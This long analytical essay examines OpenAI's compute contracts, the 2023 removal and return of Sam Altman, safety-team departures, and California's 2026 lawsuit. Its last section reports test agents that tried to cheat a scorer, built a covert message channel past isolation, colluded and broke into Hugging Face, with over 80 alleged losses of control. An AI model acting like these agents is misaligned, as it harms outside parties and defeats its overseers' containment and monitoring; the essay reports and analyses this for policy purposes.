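OpenAI rents nearly all its chips. It had no debt and only $46 million of capital spending in a quarter, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*. In February 2026 it gave investors a spending target for compute of about $600 billion by 2030. A document shown to prospective investors the next month put its commitments at about $665 billion, as Tech Newsday's *OpenAI flags reliance on Microsoft and compute as key risks* reported. A July presentation raised the figure to $856 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn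 for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, takes the July number from the Financial Times and warns that it may include infrastructure that the February one left out. All these figures are secondhand reports of plans and totals, and the contracts themselves are mostly secret.

Microsoft (2026) outlines its agreement with OpenAI, as amended in April 2026. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, but OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, though the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. The announcement does not give the amounts. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the share at 20%, and PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts the cap at $38 billion. Particle News reports that OpenAI has committed to buying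 $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

PitchBook's analysts think OpenAI can break even before its largest bills arrive only if the cap on its payments to Microsoft holds. If a judge had cancelled the Microsoft agreement while unwinding OpenAI, the earlier, uncapped terms might have come back, and OpenAI would then have owed Microsoft more. Musk wanted to take money away from Microsoft, so his lawyers would have had to draft that part of the order carefully to avoid giving it more.

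The best evidence on how a supplier could react is OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of AI chips. CoreWeave (2025) values its deals with OpenAI at up to about $22.4 billion in total. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement*, which Altman signed in May 2025, is public with some redactions. The customer is OpenAI OpCo, LLC, an operating company well below the nonprofit in the corporate structure. Either side may transfer the contract without the other's consent in a corporate reorganisation, so putting OpenAI under a different parent should not by itself end its supply of chips. However, part of that clause is redacted and could limit the right to transfer.

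Other clauses give OpenAI less protection. CoreWeave may suspend service if an injunction expressly requires it to, but only for as long as necessary, and it must help OpenAI challenge the injunction if asked. It may also cut OpenAI off for unpaid bills after a notice period. OpenAI must warn CoreWeave as soon as it expects to be unable to pay at any time in the next four months, so a freeze on new investment could alarm CoreWeave while OpenAI was still paying on time. Loan papers on Boardroom Alpha show that CoreWeave assigned part of an earlier OpenAI contract to a subsidiary that borrows money, so CoreWeave's lenders would be worried too.

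Either party may also end the contract if the other enters insolvency, receivership or liquidation proceedings. If a judge put a receiver in charge of OpenAI OpCo, even to protect safety, CoreWeave could gain the right to end the contract. A receiver over the nonprofit alone probably wouldn't give CoreWeave that right, since the nonprofit isn't a party. After a termination, CoreWeave must keep the service running for a transition period of undisclosed length, and can then rent the servers to someone else.

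The CoreWeave agreement suggests that an unwinding would reduce OpenAI's compute fairly slowly, mainly by leaving the company with less money to buy it. Amazon's cloud contract, under which OpenAI says it will use two gigawatts' worth of Amazon's Trainium chips, may have different terms.

### Which work would lose its chips

Less compute could reduce a lab's safety work, leave it unchanged, or increase the amount done for each new model. Suppose a hypothetical lab has 100 units of compute and uses 50 to serve customers, 45 to train models and run experiments, and 5 for safety testing and alignment research. If it releases four models a year, each gets 1.25 units of safety work.

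Suppose the lab's total resources fall from 100 units to 80 and it can train only three models a year. If every activity shrinks by a fifth, safety work falls from 5 units to 4, but each model gets 1.33, slightly more than before. If the lab keeps safety work at 5 units, each model gets 1.67. If managers take 3 of those 5 units to keep customers happy, each model gets 0.67, about half the original amount. The same court order could lead to any of these outcomes, depending on how managers divide the budget without a judge present.

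There is little public evidence on how labs divide their compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to research and training and the rest to serving users. The estimate does not list safety separately, and the company is now many times larger.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured so far to a team working on how to control AI more capable than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". If that team had trouble getting compute while OpenAI was growing fast, a team without a public promise would probably have more trouble in a year of cuts.

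The cuts would also fall unevenly within safety work. SB 53 makes it risky for managers to skip the pre-launch tests that OpenAI promised in its published framework. Alignment research that might produce results in three years has no such protection, and it uses the same chips and many of the same skills as training the next model. A court that reversed the recapitalisation could have reduced the risk to this research by ordering OpenAI to keep safety compute at its previous level, measured in chip time, until the appeal ended.

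### A worked example: six months behind

Rivals would keep improving their models while OpenAI sorted out its ownership. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, allows a rough estimate of how far a delay would set OpenAI back. Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 in its *Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, up from the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch estimated in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

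At 14 points a year, a lab that stops for six months misses 7 points of progress. The record is 5 points above the previous high. A lab with a lead that size would lose it after a little over four months and restart about 2 points behind a rival that had kept going. OpenAI does not have a lead that large, since Epoch found within a week that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2.

A complete halt is an extreme assumption, since an unwinding would more likely have slowed OpenAI down. The loss would then equal the yearly pace of progress multiplied by the fraction of progress lost and by the number of years the slowdown lasted. Fable 5.2 is also above the trend line that earlier models followed, so the second column shows the loss if the true pace is twice as fast.

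| Disruption at one lab | Points lost at 14 a year | Points lost at 28 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Complete halt for six months | 7 | 14 |
| Half the usual progress for a year | 7 | 14 |
| Four-fifths of the usual progress for a year | 2.8 | 5.6 |

The calculation assumes that progress is linear and that the rival keeps to the trend, although the trend tracks the best score from any lab and a single company's scores rise in jumps. It ignores finished but unreleased models, which could hide a halt for months. It also leaves out the progress the delayed lab could make by copying others' discoveries, so it probably overstates how long the lab would stay behind. A gap of 2 or 3 points might be hard to distinguish from noise in the benchmarks. Still, the leading labs are close enough that a moderate disruption could determine which one is ahead.

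The effect on safety depends on how the other labs respond. They might simply take over. Carl Tobias, a law professor quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), expected AI to continue "even if it isn't OpenAI". CoreWeave could rent its chips to a competitor instead. Anthropic could afford them, since by Landymore's account it raised $81 billion when it went public, though it too depends on investors who supply its compute. A different company would then release models of about the same ability at about the same time. Whether that is safer depends on how well that company tests its models and guards their weights. Microsoft could meanwhile go on selling OpenAI's existing models under its licence.

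A weaker OpenAI might instead ease the pressure on its rivals to rush. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each team chooses how much care to give up for speed. In the model, a team that is well ahead can be careful, while closely matched teams cut corners. If OpenAI were tied with another lab, slowing it would give that lab some room to be careful. But it could also leave OpenAI in a closer contest with the third-placed lab, and OpenAI's managers, short of money, might then take risks they would have refused when it was ahead.

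If customers, researchers and chips moved to rivals within months, and those rivals kept or sped up their release schedules, that would favour the takeover account. The next step would then be to compare test results, security and past incidents at the companies that gained. If rivals instead waited longer to release finished models, or gave outside testers more time, that would favour the idea that the race would ease. Past delays at individual labs could already provide a small test, but labs seldom publish when they finished training a model, so outsiders can't measure how long testing took.

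The takeover account seems more likely for late 2026. Anthropic has money and is level with OpenAI, and Google is also close to the front, so each could still expect to face a serious competitor if OpenAI were in trouble.

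## OpenAI's removal of its chief executive in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly every employee threatened to resign, and by late the following Tuesday the board had agreed to take him back. OpenAI's staff could leave within a week, while a shortage of money would take months to weaken the company. The episode is the closest observed case of a frontier lab suddenly losing its leader, but it is an imperfect guide to a court order, because no judge had heard evidence and the directors who dismissed Altman were free to change their minds.

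Most of the people involved later testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit. Their testimony supports much of what journalists had reported from unnamed sources, and it complicates the popular story that the board fired Altman over AI safety.

### The case against Altman

The board had six members: Altman, Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders. The outsiders were Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on 16 November Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The only explanation they gave the public was that Altman had not been "consistently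 candid" with them.

Sutskever confirmed at trial that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In an October 2025 deposition, he said he had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. The outside directors then asked him for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email, partly because he was afraid it would leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

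Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for the removal (Fortune, 2026) and described a pattern of dishonesty and resistance to oversight. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal). McCauley told the court that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

The safety concerns mainly involved the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review risky models before release. According to Local News Matters (2026), Toner testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without that review and that Altman told the directors it didn't need one. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the review. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of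 Perjury*).

Sutskever was a weaker witness on this point. He admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. Murati had told him about it and had supplied most or all of his screenshots, and he had not checked her account with the other people involved. He also did not recall the directors discussing whether to question them. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

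In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed Altman's dismissal to a loss of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety as a cause. That explanation now looks too simple, since two of the four directors who signed the dismissal have said under oath that they could not rely on Altman for information, and Toner said this included information about safety risks. But Murati, whose complaints did much to persuade the board, testified that they were "completely management related". Altman told the jury that he had not tried to deceive anyone and regretted the "misunderstandings", according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

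A court would probably not have removed Altman on the evidence the board had that week. It would have wanted to hear from Murati in person, and from the lawyers whose advice Altman had allegedly misreported.

### The five days

Altman was in Las Vegas to watch a Formula 1 race when Sutskever told him on a video call that he was fired. Altman asked how he could help, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. The board also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that evening.

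Over the weekend the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever testified that he didn't know who had approached whom. He remembered a call on which Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, sounded excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. He opposed the idea but recalled that the other directors were much more open to it, Toner most of all. The merger would have combined two of the leading labs under managers whom many OpenAI employees regarded as rivals.

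Murati, meanwhile, was trying to bring Altman back. The two exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. At about half past two Altman asked how the talks were going, and she replied, "Directionally very bad." The board had decided to replace her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch, who would be OpenAI's third chief executive since Friday.

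On Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone else who wanted to join. OpenAI's employees sent the board a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men. Murati signed first, although her complaints had helped cause Altman's dismissal. Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, also signed.

Field counts more than 750 signatures. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on Bloomberg, reports that more than 700 of about 770 employees signed. That is at least 91% of employees, or about 97% if Field's count is right. The counts may differ only because they were made at different times, as people kept signing.

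The board agreed late on Tuesday to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman agreed to an investigation and did not get his board seat back until March 2024. According to California Insider, he later said that the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure.

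The directors had at first seemed ready to let the company collapse. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Sutskever testified that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed, Toner answered that this could be consistent with its mission. That is a defensible view of a charity's duties, but by Monday a collapse would have moved most of the researchers and their work to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could have delayed a release.

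### Why nearly everyone signed

Many employees liked Altman and believed in him. He had raised the money for their research and, a year earlier, overseen the launch of the industry's most successful product. But loyalty can't be the whole explanation, because two of the people who signed had spent months documenting his faults.

Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell some of their holdings to investors led by Thrive Capital at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the valuation earlier in the year. The dismissal put that sale at risk. A hypothetical employee with holdings worth $2 million at the sale price could sell if Altman returned, but her holdings might be worth very little if he stayed away and her colleagues left. Signing the letter made his return more likely and carried almost no risk for her, since Microsoft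 had offered her a job. Once most of her colleagues had signed, staying behind in a half-empty company was her worst option, whatever she thought of Altman.

Some people acted for other reasons. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his own stake, which Reuters reports was worth about $5 billion by November 2025. He said he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati said similarly in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. The letter is therefore poor evidence of how many employees thought Altman should be in charge. It is better evidence of how many expected the company to fail without him, an expectation that was partly self-fulfilling.

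The threat to move to Microsoft was credible because Microsoft ran the data centres on which OpenAI trained its models and had a licence to the models, so a team that moved there could have resumed much the same research. No start-up could have offered that. But fewer people might have gone than signed. Business Insider reported that December, citing unnamed employees, that hardly anyone had wanted to work for Microsoft. Murati was worried about other companies, and on Monday morning she asked Nadella for a public show of support so that "we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

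The board explained almost nothing. Its best evidence came from Murati, who, according to Toner, had no interest in telling her team that her conversations with the board had contributed to the dismissal. Toner called her "remarkably passive" and said she was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Without her, the directors had only a one-sentence accusation to offer employees, who were also hearing from Altman and Brockman. McCauley testified that the board heard the two men were phoning staff to describe an "evil coup". Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

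### Which of these pressures a court could change

A court order would change the last of these most. A judge who removed a chief executive would have to publish findings after a trial in which named witnesses testified and the executive answered them. Some employees would reject the findings, but they would have been told the reasons for the removal.

A judge is also harder to pressure. Everyone knew that OpenAI's directors could end the crisis by reversing their decision. Employees who object to a court order can't bargain with the judge, and a letter threatening to resign would achieve little except as evidence in an appeal. But this advantage disappears if the order leaves the board free to reappoint the person removed, as the order Musk requested would have done.

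The effect on employees' holdings would depend on how the judge drafted the order. The hypothetical employee with $2 million would have much less reason to sign if the order removed one person and expressly allowed a planned share sale to go ahead, and more reason if it also unwound the company's structure.

Courts can do very little to stop employees from leaving out of loyalty to a removed leader, or to stop rivals from hiring them. American courts don't order people to keep working for an employer, and California generally voids contracts that forbid an employee to join a competitor. Another company could still offer to hire a lab's entire staff, as Microsoft did, although several thousand people would be harder to absorb than OpenAI's 770.

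A lawsuit is also slow, which could help or hurt. OpenAI's board acted in secret, so it had no successor whom staff would accept. During a long trial, a company could find one and introduce that person to the teams. But rivals could spend the same months recruiting, and the researchers most in demand could leave one at a time, without a joint letter to warn the court.

### TransPerfect, where staff could not reverse the outcome

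TransPerfect, a translation company in New York, spent almost three years under a court's supervision. Philip Shawe and Elizabeth Elting founded it in 1992 and ran it together. Elting owned half the shares, and Shawe and his mother owned the rest. By 2014 the founders were fighting over even routine decisions, and Elting sued. In August 2015 Andre Bouchard, the chief judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, appointed a lawyer named Robert Pincus as custodian to sell the company, although it was profitable. Pincus also cast the deciding vote on its board.

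Some employees backed a campaign group that lobbied and advertised against the sale, but Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the order in 2017. Shawe won the auction and bought out Elting for $385 million in May 2018. She left, and he became sole chief executive.

TransPerfect had about 3,500 full-time employees when the judge ruled. No mass resignation followed, and the company kept hiring. Its reported revenue rose 40%, from $505 million in 2015 to $705 million in 2018.

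The TransPerfect case suggests that a company can grow while a court decides who will own it, and that staff protests do not always change the result. It is much weaker evidence about losing a leader, because both founders kept their jobs until the sale closed and the protesting employees supported the one who stayed. TransPerfect's staff also did not have job offers like those AI researchers receive.

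### The Superalignment team and the losses of 2024

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to study how to control more capable AI. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, and the company gave it four years.

OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute covered only what the company had secured when it made the promise. If the company's compute doubled every year, that amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 5% after two. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips.

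Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024. Within days, OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic two weeks later. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over the alignment work, followed him there in August.

The best-known estimate of the total loss is from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring. He told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI had lost nearly half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can. About 16 remained. This is one former employee's count, and others might define the group differently.

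Ordinary turnover would not explain a loss that large. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 67% of OpenAI's recruits were still there after two years, or about 18% leaving each year. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a year, but Kokotajlo counted about 14 departures.

That autumn, OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the team, testified that members could look for other jobs at OpenAI but that she saw none in which she could continue the work. According to the Mendocino Voice, she said the Superalignment team ended in the same period, but it had ended in May.

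### What caused the departures

Safety researchers had been leaving OpenAI over disagreements with its leaders long before anyone tried to remove Altman. According to 中国企业家杂志's account of Hao's book, some members of Dario Amodei's team concluded after Microsoft's first investment in 2019 that Microsoft had received more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had told them. Amodei and several colleagues left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic.

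Leike's account also suggests older disputes, since he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities "for quite some time". He is unlikely to have left just because the board lost, as he had publicly called on it to resign during the crisis. Compute and the attention given to products are better explanations, and both would have been problems even if the directors had never acted.

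The dismissal seems to have directly driven away few safety researchers. Most who left because of it would probably have gone in November or December 2023, but the best-known departures came between February and August 2024. The Superalignment team also published one of its main papers in December 2023, on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one.

That timing fits the reinstatement better. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. In May 2024 Vox reported, citing people who knew the company, that safety-minded staff had gradually lost trust in Altman and that his conduct during the crisis had deepened their distrust. Sutskever said he left for a different reason, a new research idea that suited a new company. But he had stopped coming to the office after November, and his team had lost its most senior advocate.

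The older disputes were therefore probably the main cause, and the reinstatement brought forward departures that might otherwise have taken years. This judgement rests on a handful of public statements. Only OpenAI knows when each of the 14 or so people left and what they said on leaving.

People who support a failed removal can also lose their positions. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats in the settlement, and Sutskever left within six months. Murati left in September 2024. The board had partly relied on her criticism, according to a New York Times report cited by Fortune (2024). Of the five people who had supplied the evidence or voted on it, only D'Angelo still had a role at OpenAI a year after the removal. A court could unintentionally put supporters in a similar position. If it removed a chief executive and an appeals court suspended the order, the executive would return to manage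 employees who had testified in favor of the removal.

### Safety staffing in 2025 and 2026

In May 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI. He included those who build guardrails for products, write policies for how models should behave, and investigate misuse. Kokotajlo had counted only people concerned with AGI, so safety staffing may not have grown more than tenfold after 2024, as the two figures would imply. Still, they suggest that OpenAI replaced people or hired new ones for the work closest to its products. Kolter said that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety.

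Senior people kept leaving. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress, left at the end of 2025. In December 2025 Altman advertised for a new head of preparedness, the team that tests models for catastrophic risks. In July 2026 the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left as the company merged safety with research under a new vice president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The next month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team during the same reorganisation, but OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

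A merger of this kind does not necessarily mean fewer safety staff or less testing. Safety staff who sit with the researchers may see new models earlier. But they report to someone who is also responsible for producing those models, which makes it harder for them to argue for a delay.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of an incident in July, when its test agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. He said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company had cited her access to an executive's email, which it had given her for recruiting (Forlini,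 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI as writing that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, and it has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's leaders that colleagues had become "afraid to speak" and that the company might use their case to restrict outside auditors.

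A court-appointed monitor would depend on employees in Korbak's position to explain what a test measured and what it missed. The order appointing the monitor could require OpenAI to notify the judge before dismissing any of these employees. The company could still fire someone who leaked secrets, but it would have to show the judge its evidence first.

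## California's suit against OpenAI over escaped test agents

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose OpenAI's recapitalisation a little over a year before the state sued the company. In return, he and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained safety promises from OpenAI. A court order would add to those promises, so its value depends partly on what they already cover.

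### The agreements of October 2025

Jennings had been reviewing the plan since October 2024, with outside lawyers and a financial adviser. Under Delaware law she represents the people whom a charity exists to benefit. For OpenAI they are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Bonta's office put its terms into a contract with OpenAI, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). These are the main safety terms, most of which Delaware obtained too:

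- On safety and security issues, the mission is the only thing that OpenAI Group's directors may take into account. They must ignore stockholders' financial interests and everything else.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit, and a separate contract gives it "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's safety and security actions in developing and deploying models.
- The committee can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
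- The committee's chair, who cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, may attend all meetings of that company's board and board committees. The chair receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus any additional information they get about safety and security.
- OpenAI Group must give the nonprofit, without charge, the staff, research and models it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.
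- Within a year, at least one more director must serve on the nonprofit's board alone.

California also kept an oversight role. Senior people from OpenAI Group must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit's board committees must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control at OpenAI Group, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in the nonprofit's right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Bonta can hire experts to examine any of these changes at the nonprofit's expense. He must also receive advance notice of any material change to that committee's authority. OpenAI Group must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. Delaware receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

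The California agreement is a contract, so a breach would not put OpenAI in contempt of court. Bonta would first have to sue in San Francisco Superior Court, where both sides agreed to take their disputes. None of the terms expressly requires OpenAI to tell either state when a model escapes from a test.

The committee's power also depends on what it knows. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that opposed the restructuring, committee chair Zico Kolter testified at Musk's trial that the committee had formally asked OpenAI to delay a model twice and had met no resistance. That is evidence that the committee can slow a release. But the group found no sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time directors, had any staff of its own. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named the extra director who was to serve only the nonprofit.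 Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics raised the question of independence when the deal was announced, and that OpenAI did not answer a newsroom's request for details.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can break into software through a specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. Some had impossible tasks because nobody could exploit the specified flaw, and those agents began looking for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. They found they could leave each other messages in the internal store from which they installed software.

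Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, apparently more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal answers. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

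California's case depends heavily on what OpenAI knew beforehand, which METR's investigation largely did not cover. Not For Private Gain has compiled a timeline, mostly from OpenAI's disclosures. Agents had been using an earlier message board since 12 May. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI has monitors that read an agent's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It discovered its agents' role only after Hugging Face reported the attack.

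It is not publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's responsibilities include model development, so it could probably have demanded a pause in testing. If nobody told it, the 2025 agreements failed because they didn't require anyone to report such warnings to the committee, and a court could add that requirement without changing who runs the company.

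### What Bonta alleges and what he wants

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in an environment they could exploit. He also alleges that the attack was one of many. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and the targets he lists include foreign government databases of health information.

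Bonta relies partly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that these assurances were misleading and that the company broke its own internal policies. The claim about misleading assurances would be harder to bring against a lab that had promised less.

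His other ground is public nuisance, which doesn't require a broken promise. But he will have to persuade a judge that OpenAI's testing still endangers the public after the changes it made over the summer. In an earlier California case, courts ordered paint manufacturers to pay for removing lead paint from homes. Lead paint stays on a wall until someone removes it, whereas the danger from a future experiment depends on how OpenAI runs it.

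The main requests, listed in the complaint's title, are abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and "other equitable relief". *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits they generated. Xinhua reports that the suit also seeks restitution and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

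The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 escapes is one violation, two defendants could owe at most $400,000, which would not affect OpenAI's behaviour. If a judge counted one violation for each of a million Californians who had read a misleading assurance, the maximum would be $5 billion. Judges can go well below the maximum, but California courts have counted individual marketing messages before, in a case over pelvic implants that cost Johnson & Johnson about $302 million. A penalty in the billions would take money from OpenAI's compute budget when investors are already hesitant. The claim for profits is harder to estimate because an internal test earns nothing. Bonta would have to connect the test to income from models OpenAI later sold.

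Neither the title nor the press accounts mention removing anyone, appointing a monitor or changing OpenAI's ownership, so California seems to be seeking a conduct remedy. The court could go further, because section 17203 of California's Business and Professions Code allows it to appoint a receiver where necessary to stop unfair competition. A judge would be very unlikely to start with a receiver, but might consider one if a lab repeatedly defied an injunction. Because the Foundation is also a defendant, an order could reach the directors who choose OpenAI Group's board and sit on the safety committee.

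Bonta does not appear to be suing over a breach of the 2025 agreement, because the statutes on the suit's title page are not charity laws. The agreement preserves both sides' rights in other litigation, so OpenAI can hardly argue that Bonta accepted the way it tests models when he accepted its corporate structure.

Bonta did not name Sam Altman, but he listed 100 unidentified defendants, which California allows so that a plaintiff can add people later. Florida named Altman in a suit filed on 1 June 2026 over the harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to its users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) seeks an injunction and the abatement of a public nuisance, as California's does, but the state also wants to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts,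 including negligence and product liability. Personal liability would leave Altman in his job but give him a reason to take more care, or at least to have lawyers approve more of his decisions. It would probably do little for the testing of unreleased models, since Florida's case concerns a product that people already use.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri complained that California was targeting one company for a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

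He has a point about the other labs. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, after the companies accidentally left them connected to the internet. Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's incident as arguably the most serious in scope, sophistication and impact. Even if it were typical, that wouldn't excuse misleading statements. The other labs' incidents could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, though normal precautions can be inadequate.

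The objection is a stronger argument against a severe order than against the suit itself. If no lab can yet guarantee that its agents will stay contained, a judge can't sensibly order OpenAI to guarantee it. An order that halted OpenAI's tests would also leave its competitors free to continue theirs. Bonta could reduce that risk by seeking terms other labs could adopt, and by investigating those labs too.

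The case is at an early stage. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer was probably not yet due in early December. In a newsletter on 22 November, Bonta repeated that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

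### What an injunction might require

SB 53 leaves a gap that an injunction could fill. As Not For Private Gain points out, the framework that OpenAI published to comply with that law mostly covers models deployed externally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside the company. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework also covers internal models, but the company is freer to change or ignore it. A judge could impose rules about testing, which are easier to enforce than the general promise of "safety-first" development that Musk relied on.

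A containment rule could forbid OpenAI from testing a model's hacking abilities on any system with a route to the internet or a service through which agents could reach one another. If OpenAI had met that standard in July, the agents could not have organised the attack as they did, through a message board they built with only the permissions they needed to install software. OpenAI has already announced more isolated test environments and tighter internet restrictions, so the rule would mainly stop it from relaxing these measures when a deadline approached.

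Such a rule would make tests less realistic. Customers let agents browse the web and install software, and a tester who blocks both may learn less about how a model will behave after release. Technical requirements also go out of date, although a judge can revise them, as a federal judge did with the utility PG&E. A better rule would probably require a separate team to try to break out of each environment before a test begins and to send the results to the Safety and Security Committee.

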